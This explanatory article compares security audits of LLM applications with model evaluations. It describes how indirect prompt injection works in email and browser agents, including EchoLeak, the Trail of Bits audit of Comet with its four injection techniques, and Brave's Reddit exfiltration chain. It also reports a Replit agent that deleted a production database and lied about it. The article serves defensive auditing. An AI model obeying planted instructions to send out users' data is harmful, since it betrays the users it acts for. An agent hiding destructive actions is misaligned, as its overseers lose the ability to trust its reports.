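# Continuous security auditing of AI systems: external audits and how they differ from model evaluations

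## What is a security audit of an AI system, and what is a model evaluation?

A security audit of an AI system examines how an attacker could misuse an application built on an AI model. The auditor inspects the application's code, data, permissions and servers, and records each weakness in a report. A model evaluation tests the model by itself to see what it can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Both practices have developed around large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. People easily confuse the two because both can involve attacking an AI system and recording what happened.

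### A mail assistant

A small company might sell an email assistant. A customer connects a mailbox and can ask the assistant to summarize the morning's messages or reply to a supplier. The assistant reads the inbox, fetches web pages that the messages link to, and can send mail in the customer's name. The company rents the model from a large AI developer rather than training its own, so its software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back.

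The rented model only produces text, so it can't send email itself. Instead, it writes a request to send a particular message to a particular address, and the company's code carries out the request using the access the customer granted. An application in which a model chooses actions and ordinary software performs them is called an agent. Everything around the model is part of the application: the standing instructions the company puts before every conversation (the system prompt), the functions for reading, fetching and sending (the tools), the screen the customer sees, the logs and the hosting.

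Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make the same distinction in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. For them, a model is the trained network, and a system is that network integrated into an application with an interface, data pipelines and filters. They add that one model can underlie many systems with different risk profiles. If the mail company removed the send function, an attacker would have much less to gain, but the model's test scores would not change. The company could also switch to another developer's model and leave every permission in place.

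### The basic terms

An audit starts from a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and against which routes of attack. For the mail assistant, it might list the contents of the mailbox and the power to send mail as the things to protect, a stranger who knows only the customer's address as the attacker, and incoming messages and linked web pages as the routes. It might exclude a thief holding the customer's unlocked laptop. The threat model directs auditors to trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The assistant has one where a stranger's message enters the model's input, and another where the model's output reaches the code that sends mail.

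A security audit is a scoped examination of the system against such a threat model, or against a set of written criteria, and ends in a report of findings. Each finding describes one weakness, with a severity rating and usually a proposed fix. For example, an auditor might record that the assistant sends mail to unfamiliar addresses without asking the customer, rate this as high severity, and propose a confirmation step.

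Many audits include a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the running system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes penetration testers as specialists who work under rules agreed beforehand and chain together subtle weaknesses to achieve a concrete goal, such as stealing sensitive data. Red teaming is also a form of authorised attack, but its target can be a model or a whole system, and red teams work to looser criteria than auditors do.

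A model evaluation tests a model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards and usually yields a score or a rate. An evaluator might plant hostile instructions in a thousand test emails, pass them to the model that the mail company rents, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal under the stated conditions. The evaluator can do this without access to the mail company or any knowledge of it.

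### One indirect prompt injection, step by step

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. A mail assistant is exposed to indirect injection because anyone who knows the user's address can put text in the inbox.

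OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes a hypothetical case that closely resembles that of the assistant. An attacker writes an email that looks like routine correspondence but contains a passage telling the AI system to ignore the user's request and forward tax documents to an outside address. The attack can work without the customer ever seeing this passage. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on real messages of this type that the security company Barracuda analysed. Attackers commonly hid the instructions in HTML comments, text styled to be invisible, encoded data and zero-width characters.

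The message sits in the inbox until morning, when the customer asks for a summary of unread mail. The company's code fetches the messages, combines them with the system prompt and the customer's request, and sends everything to the model as one text. If the injection works, the model outputs a request to search the mailbox for tax documents. Once the code supplies them, the model outputs a request to email them to the attacker. The code handles both requests like any others. The login is valid and the customer granted permission to send email, so a conventional check for stolen passwords or broken access rules would find nothing wrong. The model may then produce a normal summary, and the customer may notice nothing.

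The hostile text was in the prompt well before any damage occurred, and the damage was not inevitable. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, therefore distinguishes the presence of an injection from a successful attack, which occurs only when the model follows the injected instruction instead of the user's task. A filter that recognises suspicious wording detects only the presence of an injection, so its accuracy does not directly show how often an attacker would obtain the documents.

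Removing the send function would block only one way of getting data out. A web address can carry data, so an assistant that fetches an address containing the stolen text delivers that text to whoever runs the site. The mail assistant has all three elements of what Willison (2025), a software developer who has followed these attacks for years, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to get data out.

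*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, in which a single crafted email could extract data from a victim's session without the victim clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and its removal of suspicious links, then sent the data out through an image that loaded automatically via an approved Microsoft address. The researchers who found the flaw reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it before publication. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich disclosed three more such attack chains in the same product in *ReLeak* (2026). According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the victim did not have to open the message; Microsoft has patched all three chains, and the discoverers know of no affected customers.

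These Copilot cases are researchers' demonstrations. The emails that Barracuda examined came from actual attackers, although the company did not say how widespread the campaign was. In one example, an attacker hid instructions in an invoice for the summarising assistant to add a false priority item about changed payment details, hoping that an employee would then wire the money. This attack does not require the assistant to leak data or send anything, because the harm comes from an employee acting on the false summary.

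### Why a model does not reliably tell data from instructions

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website's form field, and the database runs them. Programmers learned to use parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can never become a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates commands from material to work on.

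Developers try to add the missing distinction by wrapping each part of the prompt in markers that name its source, such as the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. They also train the model to give these sources different degrees of authority. The model should use a fetched web page or an email as information for its answer, but never follow instructions in it.

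Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how the network represents these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the network's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in which they had labelled everything as user text. The style of the text outweighed the label. For passages written like the model's own reasoning, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to user text.

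Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues also found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion about sources to 70% where it showed the most. The gardening test used one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, and the models in the study are more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* described the cause of the problem as still present in October 2026: trusted instructions and outside data enter the model as one sequence of tokens and pass through the same layers.

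Training can lower the success rate of prompt injection, and filters can catch some attempts, but neither can guarantee to prevent it. OpenAI, which has commercial reasons to be optimistic, considers it unlikely that prompt injection will ever be fully "solved". David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can manipulate into misusing them, and limiting what the surrounding software lets it do. He passes on the rule that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, the mail assistant could not send mail while a stranger's message was in the prompt. An auditor can check the application's code for such a rule, whatever model the company rents.

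### Security and safety

Security concerns what an adversary can gain, while safety concerns harm whether or not an adversary is involved. If the assistant drops the word "not" when summarising a doctor's message, that is a safety failure, because the customer may come to harm even though nobody attacked the system. If an attacker uses an injected email to extract the customer's tax documents, that is a security failure. Brundage and colleagues define the terms so that they overlap, with safety covering accidents and deliberate misuse, and security including preventing adversaries from hijacking an AI system to cause harm.

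A demonstration by OpenAI falls under both. The company had trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent, and the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came upon the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Zenity Labs, a security research group, describes the case and notes that the agent detected the injection after OpenAI's update. The attack breached security because someone with no rights over the account controlled it, and the user could have lost their job. The harm can also be physical. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a target and turn on a boiler.

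The user would have been just as badly off if the agent had sent that resignation because it misread something, with no attacker involved. Some controls therefore protect against both attacks and mistakes. Asking the user to confirm before the agent sends any email would stop both the forged resignation and the mistaken one, provided the user reads the request.

### Where auditing comes from, and why buyers want an outsider

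Security auditing takes much of its method from software penetration testing, which has had written standards for years. The United States standards agency NIST, for example, published a technical guide to security testing in 2008. Testers try to break into a system because defences that look sound on paper often fail against someone trying to get through. Brundage and colleagues point out that although an easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, a better-funded attacker may still succeed where testers fail.

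The idea of an independent opinion that strangers can rely on comes from finance. According to Brundage and colleagues, modern financial auditing emerged in the 19th century alongside large flows of capital across borders, notably to American railways. An auditor could go through a railway's books, which overseas investors could not do themselves. The auditor sees confidential records, compares them with the company's public claims, and publishes a conclusion but not the records.

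A business that wants to buy the mail assistant is in a similar position. It cannot read the vendor's code or inspect its servers, and the vendor has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust self-assessment, and both apply here. Commercial pressure pushes internal teams to narrow their checks or sign off early, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. An outside report also saves each customer from paying for its own investigation. Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from demand for such work. Finance offers them a model, but it also shows that an outsider paid by the client is not automatically independent. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $27 million from it for consulting and $25 million for auditing before Enron collapsed in scandal.

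### How usage varies

Writers on AI disagree about what "audit" and "evaluation" mean. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of models, systems or the organisations behind them, so an audit in their sense contains evaluations. They propose auditing the leading AI developers as whole organisations, and they leave aside companies that build on a rented model, such as the maker of the mail assistant. Hurel and colleagues count red teaming and tests of a model's security as "third-party evaluation", which they distinguish from checks of deployed systems against the rules of a particular sector. Other authors call any outside evaluation an audit.

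Security audits and model evaluations differ most clearly in what they examine. A security audit examines a whole system, which for an LLM application means the model together with its prompts, data, tools, permissions and hosting, while a model evaluation tests only the model. An audit is external when the auditor neither built nor operates the system. By this definition, a specialist firm that the mail company hires to examine its assistant carries out an external audit, whereas the same work by the company's own engineers is an internal audit. If an outside laboratory measures how often the rented model obeys planted instructions, that is a third-party evaluation of the model and doesn't count as an audit of the mail assistant.

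## What does a security audit of an LLM application cover?

An audit of an LLM application follows data through the product, from the customer's login to the actions the software takes on the customer's behalf. Much of the work is the same as for any web service. The main difference is that the auditor assumes an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and checks what the rest of the application would then allow.

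An auditor can test whether the mail assistant would send documents to a stranger by planting an instruction in an email and watching whether the model obeys. The result is a rate, because the model may obey the instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. The auditor can also bypass the model, send the company's code the request that a fooled model would have written, and check whether the code sends the email or refuses. *AI security testing*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends doing both. It warns that a control written only into the system prompt provides no enforcement against injected instructions.

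### Login and prompt assembly

A common access control flaw is that the server checks who the user is but not whether the requested item belongs to them. To test for this, the auditor opens two accounts, logs in to one, and requests a message from the other by its identifier. The auditor also uses the same ordinary account to call functions meant only for administrators. Promptfoo, a red-teaming tool, automates both attacks through the AI system, which may have broader access than the user. The application passes if it refuses every request, whether sent directly to the server or through the AI system, and returns nothing from the other account.

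A shared credential can undermine a secure login. If the assistant reaches every mailbox through one powerful service account, the mail provider cannot tell which customer a request is for. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose powerful access token leaks to a less privileged agent. An attacker then asks that agent to make a private code repository public, and the leaked token lets it do so. The auditor therefore traces which credential accompanies each request. To pass, the application must use a credential that opens only the requesting customer's mailbox.

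Prompt assembly is the step that builds the model's input. Developers sometimes put passwords or access rules in parts of the input that users do not normally see, such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this hidden text, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Developers should keep secrets out of it and never rely on it alone to decide who may do what. An auditor with access to the code can read the prompt directly instead of tricking the model into revealing it. The design passes if reading the complete text would give someone no additional access.

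### Retrieved documents and memory

Many applications search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage and are kept in a vector store. The typical flaw is that the search doesn't check whether the user has permission to read the passages it returns. For example, a company wiki might block junior staff from opening a salary file, while the index built from that wiki returns passages from the file to anyone.

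OWASP recommends querying the index directly with different users' credentials and comparing the results with the permissions on the original documents. A search that returns passages the user is not allowed to read fails the test even if the model does not use them, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary. The auditor should also delete or restrict a document and check that it disappears from the index and every cache.

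A second flaw is that outsiders can add text to the collection. The auditor plants a document through a route a real attacker could use, such as a wiki edit or an upload, confirms that the search returns it, and then tests whether the model acts on it. Without the search check, the auditor could mistake a broken index for a model that resists injection. Some planted documents should be only loosely related to the question, since searches can return unexpected passages. The application passes only if the planted text triggers no unwanted action or disclosure over repeated runs.

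Some assistants also keep notes between conversations, and an injection saved in these notes can affect later conversations. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered long-term memory and influenced the assistant's behaviour weeks later. To test for this, the auditor sends a message telling the assistant to remember a false claim, asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, then inspects the stored notes and starts a new conversation. The application passes if it stored nothing from the message without the customer's approval.

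### Tools, permissions and model output

An application has what OWASP calls "excessive agency" when it gives its model more functions, permissions or freedom to act than the task needs. The auditor lists every tool and permission, checks which feature depends on each one, and sends forbidden requests directly to the code that runs the tools.

Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, relays four controls from Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list and works for Exabeam, a security company. Each can serve as a pass criterion:

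- Tools are read-only where reading is enough.
- Requests carry the user's own limited identity.
- A checkpoint in ordinary code stands between the model and anything it can affect.
- A person approves whatever would be hard to reverse.

National cybersecurity agencies give similar advice in their May 2026 guidance on agents, which recommends starting with low-risk tasks and applying least privilege, meaning no more access than a task requires (Trent, 2026, *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

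An audit should test human approval separately. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker poisons the memory an assistant uses to check payments against policy. The assistant then tells a finance worker that a fraudulent payment meets policy requirements, and the worker approves it. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusion or a flood of requests makes reviewers miss problems they would normally catch. The confirmation screen should show the recipient and content of the pending request itself, because an attacker may have influenced the model's description of it.

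Model output can also do damage without a tool call. A browser may run a script or load an image contained in the output, and a command-line window may execute control codes hidden in it. The data stolen in EchoLeak left through an image that the browser loaded. An auditor can write such output by hand and feed it to the display code. The code passes if it shows harmless text and the auditor's server, named in the image link, receives no request.

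### Components, hosting, logs and spending

An application can inherit weaknesses from outside components, including software packages, models, data and tool servers. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a tool server can change its behaviour after the company has approved it. The auditor compares the installed components with the company's inventory, then replaces one with a tampered version in a test copy of the application. The application passes only if its components have fixed versions and verified signatures, and it refuses to load the tampered one.

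The auditor runs a conventional penetration test on the hosting, with extra attention to features that fetch addresses or run code. The auditor gives the mail assistant a link to an address inside the company's network to see whether the server will retrieve pages that outsiders cannot reach. Code execution carries a larger risk. In a demonstration that Sotiropoulos recounts, the agent Auto-GPT visited a web page containing instructions to download and run a script. The script escaped its isolated environment and ran on the host machine. The auditor therefore deliberately runs hostile code in the application's isolated environment to check that it cannot find usable passwords, reach the internal network or escape.

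Logs often show that a customer was active but not which text led the model to act. After the other tests, someone who did not run them should try to reconstruct one attack from the logs alone. The logs pass if they identify the incoming message, the model's request, the credential used and the result. OWASP also calls for proof that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its own logs.

Spending limits matter because an attacker can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost. Limiting the number of requests is not enough, because a single request can start a long chain of reasoning and tool calls. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of the list, mentions spending caps, automatic cut-offs and limits based on the amount of text processed. The auditor submits a few very expensive requests and checks that the application stops them at its cap while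 still serving other customers.

### The OWASP lists

Auditors use OWASP's lists to check their plans for gaps. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Its latest edition came out on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Reports from before then use the 2025 edition's numbering, so the table below gives both numberings.

The 2026 edition is the first to draw on incident records. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. These records determined a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners determined the rest. Prompt injection came first because of the vote, and would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer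 clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but a low count could also reflect what those databases record. Misinformation received few votes but had many incidents. The order is therefore weak evidence about any particular application, and an auditor has little reason to test the tenth entry less thoroughly than the third.

In the last column, "yes" means an auditor can answer the main question by reading code and settings, or by sending requests directly to ordinary software.

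| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong | Testable without attacking the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker | Partly: what a fooled model could reach |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches someone with no right to it | Partly: permissions and stored data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more power than its task needs | Yes |
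| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An outside model, package or data source brings in a weakness | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts training data or stored documents | Partly: who can change the data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up costs or exhaust the service | Yes |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A believable false output leads to a bad decision | No |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Hidden text contains secrets or access rules | Yes |
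| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document index leaks, mixes or returns the wrong data | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Software trusts the model's output | Yes |

The Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the model as a component of a product. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for models that act through tools. More than 100 people and organisations contributed to the companion list, and its review board included representatives of NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. Several contributors sell products that address the listed risks. Both lists apply to the mail assistant because it is an LLM application and an agent.

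| Code | Entry | What goes wrong | Testable without attacking the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the user's goal | No |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Partly: the limits on each tool |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits too much authority | Yes |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or agent changes the agent's behaviour | Yes |
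| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs an attacker's code | Partly: what the isolated environment allows |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information persists and steers later tasks | Partly: who can write to memory |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | Yes |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Partly: whether cut-offs stop a false signal |
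| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive output wins approval for a harmful action | Partly: what the approval screen shows |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent pursues other ends | No, except for the means of stopping it |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents its entries as lessons from experience, but the evidence for them is uneven. It gives a case for six of them, and one of these, the EchoLeak case for goal hijack, was a researchers' demonstration. It gives no case for forged messages between agents or for cascading failures. Its example of a rogue agent involved no attacker: an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and then, according to the company's chief executive, hid the deletion and lied about it.

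Both lists name risks, while the AI Testing Guide is organised as a set of tests. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP's files for the guide contain 32 tests:

- The application layer has 14, including direct and indirect prompt injection, data leaks and the limits on an agent's behaviour.
- The model layer has seven, such as poisoned training sets and attempts to work out what the training data contained.
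- The infrastructure layer has six, among them supply chain tampering, resource exhaustion and violations of plugin boundaries.
- The data layer has five, ranging from the exposure of training data to data minimisation and consent.

Some tests, such as those for biased content and explainability, go beyond security. The mail company cannot run others because it rents its model and cannot inspect the training set. Most of the tests that don't require attacking the model are in the infrastructure and data layers. An auditor can check component signatures, plugin permissions and customer consent records without prompting the model. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, so its contents will probably change. Certification schemes such as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 have separate criteria.

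### A test plan for the mail assistant

The mail assistant has six trust boundaries that an auditor would mark on a diagram:

- The customer's browser sends requests to the company's server.
- Strangers' emails and linked web pages enter the prompt.
- The prompt, with private mail in it, travels to the model developer's servers.
- The model's output returns and reaches the code that reads, fetches and sends.
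- That code uses the customer's permission at the mail provider and contacts outside websites.
- The finished summary appears on the customer's screen.

The company's own storage also needs a boundary between one customer's data and another's. The plan below assumes that the assistant keeps notes between conversations and that the auditor works on a test copy with invented mail.

| Test | What the auditor does | Expected result |
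|---|---|---|
| Another customer's mail | Logs in as one customer and requests another's message by its identifier | The server refuses, returns no content and logs the attempt |
| Forged send request | Sends the tool code a request to email a file to a new address, bypassing the model | Nothing leaves until the customer confirms on a screen showing the real address and file |
| Hostile email | Emails hidden instructions to forward tax documents, then asks for a summary, 50 times with varied wording | No document leaves in any run, and the report states how often the model tried |
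| Image leak | Gives the display code a summary with an image link to the auditor's server | The server receives no request |
| Unsafe fetch | Requests an internal address, then an outside address with mailbox text added to it | The fetch tool refuses both |
| False memory | Emails a false change to a supplier's bank details, asks for a summary, then asks for the details in a new conversation | The notes contain no new details unless the customer approved them |
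| Withdrawn access | Disconnects the mailbox and searches for an old message | The old credential fails, and neither the index nor a cache returns the message |
| Runaway cost | Sends a page that leads to an endless chain of further pages | The task stops at the customer's cap, and other customers notice no delay |

Only the hostile email and false memory tests require attacking the model. In the runaway cost test, a simple program that always requests another page can replace the model. The auditor should first run an ordinary version of each test, such as sending a legitimate email to a known contact. Otherwise, a send function that never works could appear to resist attack.

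Under OWASP's procedure, auditors running the hostile email test collect known attacks, adapt them to the application, and pair each with an automatic check for success. The check should cover outgoing mail as well as suspicious text in the summary. The attack must follow the same route as real outside content, through every filter the company uses in production. Auditors then vary the wording and encoding and repeat the runs, using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product.

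Under OWASP's rule, an application fails if the possible harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is to cause it. The application may still pass if an attack succeeds but triggers a quick enough response. Both criteria depend heavily on judgement, and a company eager to pass might judge generously. Writing down the expected results before testing makes this harder to do.

The number of runs also limits what an auditor can conclude. If none of 50 independent runs succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that type could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker may also find wording the auditor never tried. The forged send request is therefore a more important test in this plan than the hostile email. If the code requires confirmation every time, a successful injection still cannot send the documents without the customer's approval.

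### Scope and exclusions

An audit of an application like this usually excludes the model's training, the model developer's servers and the source code of most dependencies. The mail company cannot show an auditor how another firm trained its model, or authorise the auditor to break into that firm's servers. Auditors could read the dependencies' code, but a modern application may use hundreds of packages, and reading them all would use up the budget. They generally check the package versions against lists of known flaws instead.

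These exclusions don't remove the risk. The application sends private mail to the model developer every time it writes a summary, so a breach there would expose the mail company's customers even if the company had done well in its own audit. The audit report can at least describe the safeguards the company relies on, such as a contract that limits how long the developer keeps prompts, and state that the auditor did not verify them.

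Limited time and money also leave gaps. OWASP advises auditors to agree in advance on minimum coverage, including which layers they will test and how deeply. For an agent, it lists four layers, which are the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. The mail assistant is a single agent, so its report should mark the last layer as not applicable rather than leave it out. OWASP treats any untested area as a finding. For example, an auditor who ran out of time before testing PDF attachments should record that, because a buyer who saw no findings about attachments would assume they were safe. Any severity rating for such an entry would be a guess, since the auditor doesn't know whether there is a weakness.

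### Do such lists encourage checkbox work?

One objection to the lists is that they encourage auditors to just tick off entries. An auditor could run one stock attack for each of the ten risks, record a pass each time, and never consider what an attacker would want from this particular company. Real attacks also combine risks from different entries. EchoLeak chained several weaknesses, and the injection filter and the display might each have looked acceptable when tested separately, even though the combination leaked data.

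When OWASP announced its red-teaming guide, it told users to identify the threats most relevant to their application and adapt the checklists to them. Its testing procedure likewise calls for attacks that fit the context, such as getting a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price. For agents, OWASP also recommends choosing an attacker's goal, such as stealing data, and pursuing it across sessions by any available path. Such a test could uncover an attack chain like EchoLeak. Once the threat model has shaped the audit plan, auditors can use the checklists to find areas it missed.

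The reply holds only if auditors follow the advice, and a list of ten risks doesn't make them follow it. A buyer can check the report for signs that they did. Test cases that name the product's own data, tools and likely attackers, as the forged send request and the false bank details do, are hard to write without studying the application. A report that could equally describe another company's product deserves less trust, however many entries it marks as passed.

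## How is an audit carried out, and what have published audits found?

One of the fullest published reports on an audit of an AI product is *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), by Hess, Hussain and colleagues at Trail of Bits, a New York security firm. Meta hired the firm to examine Private Processing, a service that uses a language model to summarise WhatsApp messages.

### The stages of an audit

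An audit begins with scoping, when the client and the auditor agree on what to examine, how long to spend and what access the auditor will have. Meta gave the auditors its source code, its documentation and access to the running machines. Six consultants worked from 3 to 28 February 2025 and spent 12 engineer-weeks in total: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application's code. The scope also included specific questions, such as whether Meta's engineers could use their privileged access to break the service's privacy guarantees.

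The next stage is threat modelling. Hess and colleagues read Meta's design documents, questioned its engineers, and grouped components with similar functions and importance into trust zones. They then listed potential attackers, including Meta's engineers, its suppliers' employees and ordinary WhatsApp users, and decided which attacks to consider. They included attacks in which an engineer installs malicious software on the servers but excluded those in which a user manipulates the model through prompt injection, so the report has no findings about prompt injection.

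During code review, auditors read the source code and configuration files, looking mainly for mistakes that normal use would not reveal. For example, a program that does not check a certificate's expiry date works normally until someone presents an expired certificate.

Live testing shows whether the system behaves as the code suggests. The team ran parts of Private Processing with tampered files and modified host software, and fuzzed its interfaces by sending them automatically generated inputs. In one test, they altered a file that the service was supposed to verify before starting. The verification failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway because Meta's build tool had ignored the configuration line that should have stopped it. An auditor who only read the configuration could easily have concluded that the check worked.

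Auditors then rate each finding. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty of exploitation separately. A flaw has high severity if it could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences. It has high difficulty if, for example, the attacker needs privileged access or must first discover another weakness. A typical entry in the report describes the flaw, gives a short scenario in which someone exploits it, and recommends a quick fix and a longer-term improvement.

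Meta received a draft report on 4 March and began repairs. The auditors returned for fix reviews in April and May, which took five engineer-days in total. In a fix review, auditors check whether each repair works and mark the finding as resolved, partially resolved or unresolved. For the file verification flaw, they confirmed that the service now refuses to start when verification fails. They examined only the code and settings related to each repair, so a fix review might not reveal new flaws elsewhere. The final report is dated 26 August 2025, almost six months after the main testing ended.

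### Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can read the page the user is viewing, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test these features before launch. Trail of Bits tested them in April 2025 and published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* in February 2026.

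The auditors divided the product into two trust zones: the user's computer, which holds the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools move data between these zones, so the auditors looked for ways an attacker could use those tools to take private data from websites where the user was logged in.

They found four techniques that made the assistant follow an attacker's instructions:

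- **Summarisation instructions:** the page tells the assistant that it must follow certain steps to summarise the page.
- **Fake security mechanisms:** the page presents the instructions as part of a security check, such as a CAPTCHA.
- **Fake system instructions:** the page formats its text to look like a message from the system.
- **Fake user requests:** the page formats its text to look like a message from the user.

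The auditors used these techniques to build five working attacks. Each was designed to make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled.

The attack that is easiest to follow used a web page supposedly split into three fragments. The page contained instructions for the assistant to fetch all three and combine them by visiting another address with their text included in it. The first fragment's address redirected to Gmail. Because the user was logged in, the assistant received the user's mail, treated it as part of the page, and put it into the final address. Visiting that address sent the mail to the attacker.

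Another attack used a fake security validator. The assistant submitted the user's mail to it for checking, and it replied that the content was safe, with "98% confidence". The user impersonation attack used two pages. The first contained a forged message from the user, saying that they had asked for a summary of the wrong page and authorising the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site. The second page used that permission to request the mail.

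One attack worked only when it contained spelling mistakes. The auditors had added a fake system warning to the fragments page, saying that the assistant risked being shut down for poor performance, and had accidentally misspelled three words, including "browsing" and "existence". When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had tried only the correctly spelled version might have recorded that the assistant resisted this attack. Trail of Bits does not report how many times the auditors ran each version, so it's unclear how consistent the difference was.

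Trail of Bits draws five recommendations from the audit:

- Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as having different levels of trust.
- Build a library of injection attacks and run it regularly.
- Give the assistant only the permissions it needs.
- Validate and monitor the AI system's input, as with any other untrusted input.

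The most dependable advice is probably to limit permissions. If an assistant cannot open Gmail while summarising an unrelated page, none of these five attacks can make it leak mail, however they are worded.

### Brave's report on the released browser

On 25 July 2025, about three months after the audit, researchers at the browser company Brave found that the released version of Comet was vulnerable to a similar attack. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a demonstration in which the attacker does not need their own website because the malicious instructions are in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag.

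A user visits the Reddit page and asks Comet for a summary. The assistant reads the hidden comment and follows its instructions. It looks up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, then starts a login that makes Perplexity email a one-time password. It opens the user's Gmail, reads the password, and posts both the address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but that protection did not help here because the assistant was acting with the user's access to each site.

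Perplexity acknowledged the report and made an initial fix on 27 July. Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August, another test suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Further testing after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully protected against this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

The auditors had already demonstrated that text on a web page could make the assistant read Gmail and send out what it found, so Brave's findings do not show that they overlooked the problem. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says that the auditors helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". His statement and Brave's findings could both be true if Perplexity blocked the auditors' five attacks but left the broader weakness in place. Changes to the browser after the audit could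 also have reopened a gap. Trail of Bits gives no severity ratings or fix review results and refers readers to Perplexity for the company's response, so its account does not settle which explanation is right.

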